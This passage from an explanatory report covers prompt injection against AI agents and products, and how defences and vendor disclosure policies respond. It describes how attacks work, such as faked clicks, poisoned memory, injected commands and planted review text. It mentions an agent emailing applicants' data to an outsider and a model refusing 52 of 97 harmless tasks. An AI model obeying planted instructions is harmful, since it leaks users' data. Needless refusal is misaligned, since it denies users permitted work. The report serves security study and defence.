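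The project's standing security policy, summarised on the Model Context Protocol site, gives a more technical reason. A tool that a user chooses to run on their own computer can already run code there, so the libraries are not designed to protect the user from it. A company that wants such protection has to provide it by isolating the tool. The policy is not a direct reply to OX, and it mainly concerns malicious tools, whereas in most of OX's cases an outsider chose the command.

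Anthropic is right that a program for starting other programs must accept some commands. A vendor whose product lets strangers write those commands has made a serious mistake of its own and can correct it without waiting for Anthropic. But so many developers made this mistake that the design probably encourages it. A safer default, with a clear way for developers to turn it off, would likely have prevented some of these flaws with little downside.

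OX's promise of instant protection is too optimistic, however, because a vendor would still have to install the new library and release an update. OX also got around a list of approved commands in a product called Upsonic by giving harmful options to a command on the list, so restricting the libraries would reduce the problem but not end it.

Anthropic and the other maintainers are still the only ones who could make that change for everyone. Under their policy, when they accept that one official library has a flaw, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, so that all the repairs can come out together. They disagree with OX about whether this behaviour is a flaw.

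### Plugins on many sites

A small shop is unlikely to build its own chatbot. It may install a plugin from another company, as thousands of other shops do, and any flaw in the plugin then affects all of them. The shops might not know which model the plugin uses.

If the plugin sends every conversation to its maker's servers, the maker can fix a flaw there for all the shops at once. If each shop runs its own copy, the maker can only publish an update, and shops that don't install it remain exposed. A shop can also create a problem the others don't have, for instance by giving the chatbot access to customers' orders.

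Add-on directories are another point of control. OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 directories of MCP tools, and nine accepted it. A directory can refuse or remove a harmful tool for all its future users, but removal does not necessarily delete copies people have already installed.

### The attacks of July 2026

In July 2026, four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) argued that all four exposed the same flaw. Adversa AI lists the targets as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors, browser extensions and agents' memory.

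The attack on Claude for Chrome does not fit this claim well. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. Its nine built-in tasks, which include reading the user's Gmail and calendar, are supposed to start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that another extension could fake the click. The browser marks such clicks as artificial, but according to TechRadar, Claude for Chrome did not check the mark.

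This is an ordinary programming mistake, which Anthropic could fix by checking the mark. As with the CoSnitch link, even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would have carried out the task. In May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic restricted what other extensions could ask for, but The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the fake click still worked in the version current on 14 July. According to IT-Branschen, Anthropic said it had already recorded the problem as part of a larger security effort.

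The victim must have installed the other extension, and by default Claude asks for approval before it acts. Users who had turned off approval would see no warning. TechRadar reports that this raised the severity score from 7.7 to 9.6.

Attacks on memory, like the one Varonis demonstrated on Copilot, depend on the model treating data as instructions, so a model that is better at telling them apart would help. The vendor could also require the user's approval before the agent saves anything from an outside source.

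ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to a user's accounts at other services, carry much the same risk as an office assistant's connectors. Vendors can reduce the damage by limiting what each connector can read or send.

In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome. The four browsers are all based on Chromium, an open-source project led by Google, and Claude for Chrome is an extension that runs inside one of them. Changes to Chromium's rules for extensions might therefore help all five products, though each vendor still decides how much its agent trusts the page and other extensions.

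Constantin's claim is reasonable if the shared flaw is that companies give agents broad access without reliably checking who is directing them. Read this way, the claim explains why limiting an agent's access is useful against all four attacks, but it is much less useful for deciding who should make a repair. Anthropic could fix the fake click flaw with a small change to its own code, but that change would not protect an agent with a poisoned memory.

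## What a vendor's fix changes

A vendor that accepts a report can respond narrowly, by blocking the attack the researcher sent, or broadly, by changing what the product can do. After Comment and Control, Anthropic blocked one command, Google added warnings to the system prompt, and GitHub looked for ways to restrict access to credentials. The table lists the main options, starting with the narrowest.

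| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one attack text or command | The attack as reported | Rewordings, and other commands with the same effect | Almost none |
| Add warnings to the system prompt | Some crude attacks | Attackers who keep rewording | Little |
| Screen incoming text with a classifier | Text that looks like an instruction | Attacks that look like ordinary data | Harmless text goes missing |
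| Retrain the model | Many kinds of injection at once | A smaller share of attacks | The model may refuse harmless requests |
| Close an exit route | Theft by that route | Other routes, and harm that needs no exit | One feature, such as outside images |
| Cut the agent's access | Actions the agent can no longer take | Misuse of the access it keeps | Tasks that need the lost access |
| Redesign so that untrusted text cannot choose actions | New actions added by an attacker | False information in permitted actions | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |

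*SPIDES* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents, observes that most defences in use are probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Warnings, classifiers and retraining all work this way.

### Nine set-ups against a persistent attacker

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested how long common defences last (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). They put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second system using the same model played the attacker, sending ten messages per round and revising them based on the replies. The researchers turned off the model's built-in safety filters to measure the added defences alone.

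The researchers compared nine set-ups: no defence, six single defences, all six together, and all except a filter on the chatbot's replies. Each secret in a reply added 0.3 to the attacker's score, and the chatbot's name or passages from the system prompt added a little more. After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. The researchers then continued until the score reached 0.9 or the attack reached 500 rounds.

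| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Checking users' messages for attacks | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Blocking replies that contain text from the system prompt | Not in 500 rounds |
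| All six together | Not in 500 rounds |

The defences that failed did so suddenly, after a long period with scores near zero. For example, the worst score against the defence that put rules at both ends of the prompt was 0.05 in the first 25 rounds but eventually reached 0.95. A vendor that tests a repair only briefly could easily miss such a failure.

The reply filter also had no leaks in six other runs, three alone and three with the other defences. (The paper reports 15,000 attacks in these runs, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. A reply containing an encoded secret would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The attacker also had little reason to try encoding, since only exact matches raised its score. In Comment and Control, GitHub's filter missed stolen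 credentials because they were encoded.

When the researchers removed the reply filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any leak to include a whole secret. A vendor can therefore limit the damage by combining weak defences.

Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They studied only users' direct attacks on secrets in a system prompt, and a vendor can avoid that problem by keeping secrets elsewhere. Still, the results are good evidence that a fixed check outside the model lasts longer than an instruction to the model.

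### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The reported attack success rate for most of these defences was originally near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The 12 defences included special prompts, retrained models, classifiers and hidden checks. One model retrained to resist injections let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against Google's classifier, Model Armor. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found ways past every defence they faced. The researchers still consider classifiers a useful extra layer because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

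The attackers had large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, could see a classifier's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. Such tests are useful for finding out whether anyone can break a defence, but they show less about how easily an ordinary criminal could.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) took up that second question in *AutoDojo*. They called the earlier study a valuable worst-case test, but objected that its attacks often needed human help, which makes them hard to repeat. The earlier study had also tested no defences that limit what an agent may do. They tested their own automated attacker on ten defences and five models. It had six rounds to improve each attack, using only how often each attempt worked and no information about which defence it faced.

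A classifier called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent it was protecting. (The figure was 71% in the 2025 study, which used a better-informed attacker and a different set-up.) PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed. The agent completed 44% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 67% without it. Repeating the user's request to the model did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but 40% of adapted attacks still succeeded, compared with 52% with no defence.

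One adapted attack shows why classifiers struggle. A user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's version of the bill looked like an ordinary invoice with a different account number. It contained no sentence that read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

Such attacks work best when the user leaves decisions to a document. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, and 17% when the user specified everything. This is awkward for vendors, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling out every detail.

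The choice of model also made a large difference. With no added defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't directly measure the effect of retraining, but it is consistent with the improvements that providers report. Retraining probably protects well against low-effort attacks, but the 2025 results give reason to doubt that it would stop a determined expert.

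Caution can also make a model less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks to Claude Fable 5, which refused 52 of them. They suspect that the model associated the test with attacks because the tasks came from a well-known security benchmark. Ordinary users might therefore see far fewer refusals.

### Closing exits and cutting access

Blocking a route by which data can leave protects the data even if the model obeys the attacker. If Microsoft Teams had not forwarded requests to arbitrary addresses, the stolen data in EchoLeak could not have left by that route. But a vendor cannot block a route that its customers need. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker could still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

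Restricting an agent's access has a similar limit. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tools according to the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks, adapted attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time with Progent. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of these tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.7% with it and 36.7% without it. Presumably an open-ended request gives Progent little basis for deciding which tools the agent will need.

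### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted text from adding actions to an agent's plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called the design the first proposed fix he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

Suppose the employee asks for a Jira ticket listing the changes in Jim's last email, and that email really comes from a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

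1. A model called the planner reads the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the changes and due date, and create a ticket.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planner cannot see it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the changes and the due date. It has no tools, so it cannot open files or send anything, even if it obeys a hidden instruction.
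4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything taken from the email keeps the email's labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. A rule might allow a ticket only if everyone who can read the Jira project may also read the data. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee to approve it.

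The stranger's instruction to copy figures from the budget would fail because the program has no step that opens the budget. The stranger could still put false information in the ticket by inventing the changes.

The labels and rules fix a weakness in an earlier design by Willison, which also used two models. In an example of this weakness from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own, so the assistant follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker. With CaMeL, the interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted source and can require the user's approval before sending.

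Someone has to write and update CaMeL's rules. If users get too many approval requests, they may start agreeing without reading them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems and describes prompt injection as "not fully solved".

### What CaMeL costs

In the AutoDojo tests, attacks on agents protected by CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, but the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate test in which none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. An agent protected by SecureClaw, the paper's own less restrictive design, completed 59. CaMeL is also significantly slower than special prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

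Much of the loss occurs because the planner has to write the whole program before the email is opened, so it cannot handle a request to do everything on a list in that email. More capable models seem to lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

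*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate how much protection reduces an agent's performance. It points out that an unprotected agent gets credit for every task it completes, although in practice a person would have to approve its risky actions. The protected agent gets credit only for tasks it completes without approval.

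Researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built an agent called Prudentia on Fides, a design similar to CaMeL, and told the planner which security rules applied. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human approval, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the list once instead of approving ten actions, but the user then has to notice anything suspicious in the list.

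### Extending CaMeL

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. Suppose a security team's agent must get approval before cutting a computer off from the network. CaMeL might analyse an alert at length before detecting that its program has no approval step. CaMeLoT rejects such a program at the start and returns it to the planner for correction. It may also reject some safe programs, because it only approximates what a program with loops will do.

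CaMeL is harder to use for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. However, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it as planned and end up on the attacker's site.

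Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent calls another. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

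The repair requires agents to pass instructions and data to each other separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The repair reduced completion of the delegated tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. If an assistant calls agents from several companies, each company would have to support this separation.

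### How much care to expect from a vendor

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether a successful prompt injection is a defect in the product. One view is that an injection alone is not a defect because nobody can eliminate the risk. GitHub's description of Guan's finding as a known limitation fits this view, as does Anthropic's statement that its review agent was not designed to resist injection. The opposing view is that vendors already have practical ways to limit access and block the routes by which data can leave, so a product without them is defective. Willison takes a similar position, arguing that blocking 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security because attackers will look for the other 1%.

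The first view is right about today's models. Determined attackers got past every defence in the 2025 study, and even CaMeL lets a stranger put false information in a ticket. If every successful injection were a defect, almost any assistant that reads outside text would be defective, and the term would not distinguish careful vendors from careless ones. But as David C argues, a risk that may never go away is a reason to limit the damage, so it does not excuse a vendor that gives the model more access than its job requires.

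The second view is right only if the limits are known and practical. They are known, since Google DeepMind developed CaMeL and Microsoft researchers developed Prudentia. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper whose 11 authors include people from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The paper recommends restricting what agents can do and calls the result a "valuable trade-off" between usefulness and security.

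Whether the limits are acceptable depends on the product. An agent that reviews code can comment on it without running commands or seeing the project's credentials, so removing that access should hardly affect its reviews, and leaving it in place is hard to defend. A general office assistant has to handle unpredictable requests, and CaMeL would probably prevent it from completing many of them. Its vendor could reasonably decide against CaMeL for now, but that would not justify leaving open a route like the one through Teams, which users did not need for their work.

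Stronger protection may also be getting less disruptive to ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested a newer design called ROPE, which allows a sensitive action only if its important details can be traced to the user. On the open-ended tasks where Progent did badly, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without ROPE and 43.3% with it, while the success rate of adapted attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate dropped more, from 36.7% to 25%. Some of the researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

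All these losses were measured on simulated tasks, which may be easier or harder than customers' actual work. A vendor can measure the loss on its own product, and if it rejects a restriction because the loss is too large, it should be able to produce the figures.

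## How flaws are reported to vendors

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft, and Aonan Guan reported Comment and Control to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The researchers told the vendors privately and published later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay gives vendors time to protect their customers before attackers can read about the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives them a reason to act.

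### The usual steps

A policy that Anthropic (2026) used until May on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies, sets out a typical process:

1. The researcher attacks only their own accounts and stops once they can show that the flaw exists.
2. They send Anthropic a private report with a working demonstration.
3. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and checks whether the flaw is real.
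4. If it is, Anthropic tells the researcher and repairs the flaw as far as it can.
5. The two sides agree on when to publish, and any notice from Anthropic credits the researcher if they want that.

The policy asked researchers to keep quiet until Anthropic gave written notice. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing, but such a rule lets the vendor decide the date. The alternative is to agree on a fixed period in advance, so that a slow vendor can't put off publication indefinitely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days.

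### What language models change

This process works best when a flaw behaves the same way every time and a corrected version removes it. Flaws in language model products often behave inconsistently and persist after an attempted fix.

A vendor may be unable to reproduce an attack that works only some of the time. GitHub gave this as one reason for closing Guan's report, which it later reopened. OpenAI's requirement that an injection succeed at least half the time spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks. An injection that works one time in ten would still succeed against about 100 people if an attacker sent it to 1,000.

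Hosted products also change without notice. Adversa AI found that the encrypted attack it had used on Grok worked much less often on Google's Gemini in August 2026 than in June, but it could not tell whether Google had changed a filter, the model or both. A researcher who wants to confirm a repair has the same difficulty, because an attack can also fail by chance or because the vendor has switched models.

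For some flaws, the reporting process has no obvious end. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 30% to 3%, the vendor may consider the report closed even though the researcher can still steal data. The two sides then have to agree on what counts as a repair before they can agree on a date.

Secrecy also protects customers only if nobody else finds the flaw before it is fixed. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) told an open-source security mailing list that his projects faced seemingly endless reports from people who had used language models to search for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop keeping them secret while maintainers fixed them. He was writing about ordinary code, but automated attackers can find injections too. Stanley gave no figures on how often two people find the same flaw, so his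 argument is a better reason to shorten the period of secrecy than to abandon it.

### What vendors' policies accept

Piao and colleagues looked for ways to report flaws to 264 AI vendors, which they drew from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They searched bug bounty platforms, vendors' websites and security.txt files, a standard place for a website to publish its security contact. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors (36%).

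About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and another 16% had a formal reporting policy but paid no rewards. The remaining 21 vendors with a reporting channel offered little more than an email address. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks.

The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles.

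| Profile | What the vendor does | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | Invites AI reports and explains the rules in detail | 9 |
| | Adds AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy | 29 |
| | Sends AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 |
| Silent (115) | Has its own policy, which does not mention AI | 66 |
| | Does not mention AI, but uses a bounty platform whose form does | 49 |
| Restrictive (103) | Has no channel that the researchers could find | 96 |
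| | Refuses reports about AI | 7 |

The nine vendors that did most to invite reports included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI and GitHub were among the eight with a separate channel. (The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, so the profiles do not quite match the count of 48 vendors that mention AI.)

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for this group because 96 of its 103 vendors had no reporting channel. Many of them may be young companies that have not yet set one up. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, for example, had such a policy but had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's computer. A researcher reading that policy could not have known whether Cursor would accept such a report.

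The study's percentages for particular flaws come from small counts. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions (71%) and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). At most 10 of the 264 vendors, about 4%, stated that they accepted reports of prompt injection. Vendors were most consistent about flaws they described by the harm to a system, such as access to another customer's data. These were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Vendors also usually accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies the vendor's proprietary model (9 of 10 mentions).

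Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had no demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said nobody could reproduce the problem consistently, and four said the risk was low. Two said they could not patch such flaws. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that model safety problems are not standalone flaws that "can be fixed directly".

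Vendors can reasonably exclude most jailbreaks for having no security effect, since a user who jailbreaks a model usually does not harm anyone else's data. Calling a behaviour expected is a weaker reason to exclude a report when a stranger's text causes that behaviour. A vendor may be unable to patch a model, but it can often change what the model has access to, so the difficulty of patching does not justify refusing a report about stolen data.

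Vendors that paid for AI flaws mostly paid their normal rates. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices, 20 paid the same rates for AI flaws as for any others, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaws.

The study shows what vendors had written by August 2025, which may differ from how they handled reports. Its sample leaves out many small companies that build simple products on other firms' models. Preliminary checks by Piao and colleagues suggest that such companies had not yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies.

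### Changes since August 2025

In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for reports of AI flaws. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the programme's managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists data theft, unauthorised actions by an assistant, help with phishing and theft of the model among the qualifying problems. The highest basic reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws over roughly the previous two years.

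OpenAI changed its policy more. It previously sent reports of AI problems to an unpaid channel, but now pays for some prompt injections through a safety bounty it opened in March 2026, and for some jailbreaks through separate campaigns that researchers must apply to join. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety.

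Anthropic's old reporting programme excluded adversarial testing of its models. On 7 May 2026 the company closed that programme to new reports and directed researchers to its paid bounty. The bounty covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and wrong answers, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits their freedom to publish.

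Anthropic has also become clearer about how it handles reports of data theft flaws. Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw described earlier, tricked Claude into uploading a user's private data to Rehberger's Anthropic account. Anthropic now accepts reports of such flaws, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

By August 2025, Microsoft had made more AI-related updates to its policy than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to reward amounts and criteria. It had also published a separate severity table for AI flaws. But in 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, still treated the injection in Guan's report as a known limitation.

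xAI had a bounty programme on HackerOne by June 2026, but it had earlier rejected reports much like the ones that OpenAI and Google now pay for. Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told xAI that Grok could leak users' messages. He answered the company's questions for several weeks, and xAI then closed all his reports as "Informational". When he found a way around a later protection, xAI closed that report too, claiming that the flaw had no practical impact, according to Embrace The Red.

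### Slow and missing answers

Adversa AI reported the encrypted attack on Grok to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through the HackerOne programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its account the next day, leaving out the text needed to repeat the attack.

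Adversa AI published 78 days after its first report, 12 days short of the usual 90. Outsiders cannot know whether xAI was working on a fix. Still, a vendor that wants more time has to ask for it, and xAI had not answered two messages, so Adversa AI had little reason to expect that waiting would help. Publication at least let users decide whether to have Grok summarise unfamiliar pages.

Adversa AI obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon from Gemini using the same method of getting hidden text past a filter that was used to steal data from Grok. It did not tell Google because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. A vendor that excludes a type of result may therefore miss a technique that could do more harm elsewhere in its products. However, Adversa AI could have tried one of Google's other channels for content problems.

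Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, faced the problem of notifying many companies at once. They studied assistants that combine text from many sources, such as a shopping site's summary of customer reviews. An attacker who controls one review does not know where it will appear among the others, so earlier attacks often failed. ObliInjection optimises the planted text to work in any position. In most tests on openly available models, one planted item among 6 to 100 succeeded nearly every time, for example by making the summary call a product useless.

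A version of the attack developed only on open models worked 24% of the time on GPT-4o. When the researchers also used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned for each word, the rate rose to 95%, and the resulting text worked 87% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wang and colleagues notified OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, Amazon, Google and TII, the research institute that makes the Falcon models, and were still "awaiting their responses" when they published. They do not say when they sent the notices, so the lack of replies is weaker evidence of neglect than the Grok case. It is also unclear what each company should have done. A model provider could train against the attack, while Amazon could also change how it builds its review summaries.

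### Researchers' legal risk

A researcher who attacks a company's product may be breaking its terms of service, even if they intend to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues identify two US laws under which a company could sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. How either law applies to an attack written in ordinary language is unsettled. OpenAI has already argued, in its dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

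In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent companies from suing. It also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives biased answers may not count as security research.

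Losing an account is a more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work. They withheld most details to protect the researchers and did not estimate how often this happened. Even if suspensions are rare, the risk could deter researchers who need the same account for other work.

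"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who follow the companies' disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them and would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did.

Attackers could abuse these promises by claiming to be researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem because it depends on what people did, so someone who stole users' data or never reported the flaw would lose the protection. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, but acknowledge that companies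 might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

Another dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic's old policy gave the company "final and sole discretion", and its current bounty does the same. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a promise the company can withdraw at will offers little protection when a finding is embarrassing. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises both sides to settle such disagreements by looking at common practice in security research.

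### How far safe harbours have spread

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the researchers found the extension's scope somewhat ambiguous. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that did not.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt it from some of their terms, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. If Microsoft adopted it, for example, a researcher testing the Jira attack would still need permission from Atlassian.

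HackerOne did not name any adopters in its announcement. It introduced its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, in 2022. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account had adopted it. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old programme lists the 2022 version as adopted, but the entry for the AI version is blank. That programme also had a sole-discretion clause, so a researcher should read the whole policy before relying on the safe harbour label.

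### One report for several vendors

Anthropic's old policy asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI companies to report it to each of them separately. This is reasonable for any one company, but it leaves the researcher with all the work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by vendors, public agencies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

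The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Most reporting forms asked only for a model's name. A report that "Claude" has a flaw may be of limited use, because the flaw could come from one version of the model, Anthropic's website or another company's product, such as Cursor.

FLARE-AI is a single form that can produce a report for many recipients. It builds on a 2025 paper led by Longpre and accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it fits a company's definition of a security problem. The form requires six answers and asks further questions only where relevant. When the reporter names a model, the software suggests developers, agencies and databases to send the report to, and the reporter chooses among them. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its own servers, since a store of unrepaired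 flaws would attract attackers.

Longpre and colleagues received advice on the design from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, MITRE and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure among companies. They say several of the organisations they worked with have agreed to connect to the system. It is still an early version, and they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It would have saved Wang and colleagues from preparing seven notices, but it could not have made the companies reply.

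Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also pays researchers who report flaws in AI products from Amazon, Cursor, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and Windsurf through its 0DIN programme. The listed rewards include $5,000 to $15,000 for making a product run unauthorised commands. A researcher can therefore be paid even if the vendor pays little or nothing for that type of flaw.

### Whether every injection needs a private report

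The security researcher Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting makes sense only for flaws a vendor can fix. If a vendor blocks one injection, researchers will find another, often the same day, and calling the flaw "fixed" gives customers false confidence. He sees an agent's exposure to injection as the result of a choice between power and risk, which customers cannot judge unless they see what can go wrong.

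Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Researchers who find a new malicious program publish its hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise the file, instead of reporting the program privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

Blocking one wording of a prompt injection achieves little, and publishing that wording is only partly comparable to publishing a malware hash. A hash identifies a malicious program without letting anyone run it, but an attacker can copy a published injection and use it at once. Companies can also add a hash to the security software on their own computers, while customers of a hosted assistant usually have to wait for the vendor to act.

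The reply to Bargury is that customers need to know about particular flaws as well as the general risk. The Next Web made this point about Comment and Control, where the vendors' silence meant that users of older versions did not know they were exposed. Had they known, they could have updated the agent, restricted its credentials or stopped running it on text from strangers. A general warning about injection would not have identified the agent they needed to change.

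EchoLeak shows why private reporting can be worthwhile even when attackers can easily replace one injection with another. The researchers' email was one of many that might have worked, but their report also revealed weaknesses in the link filter and in Teams that Microsoft could fix. Publishing the report immediately would have shown attackers those weaknesses before they were fixed.

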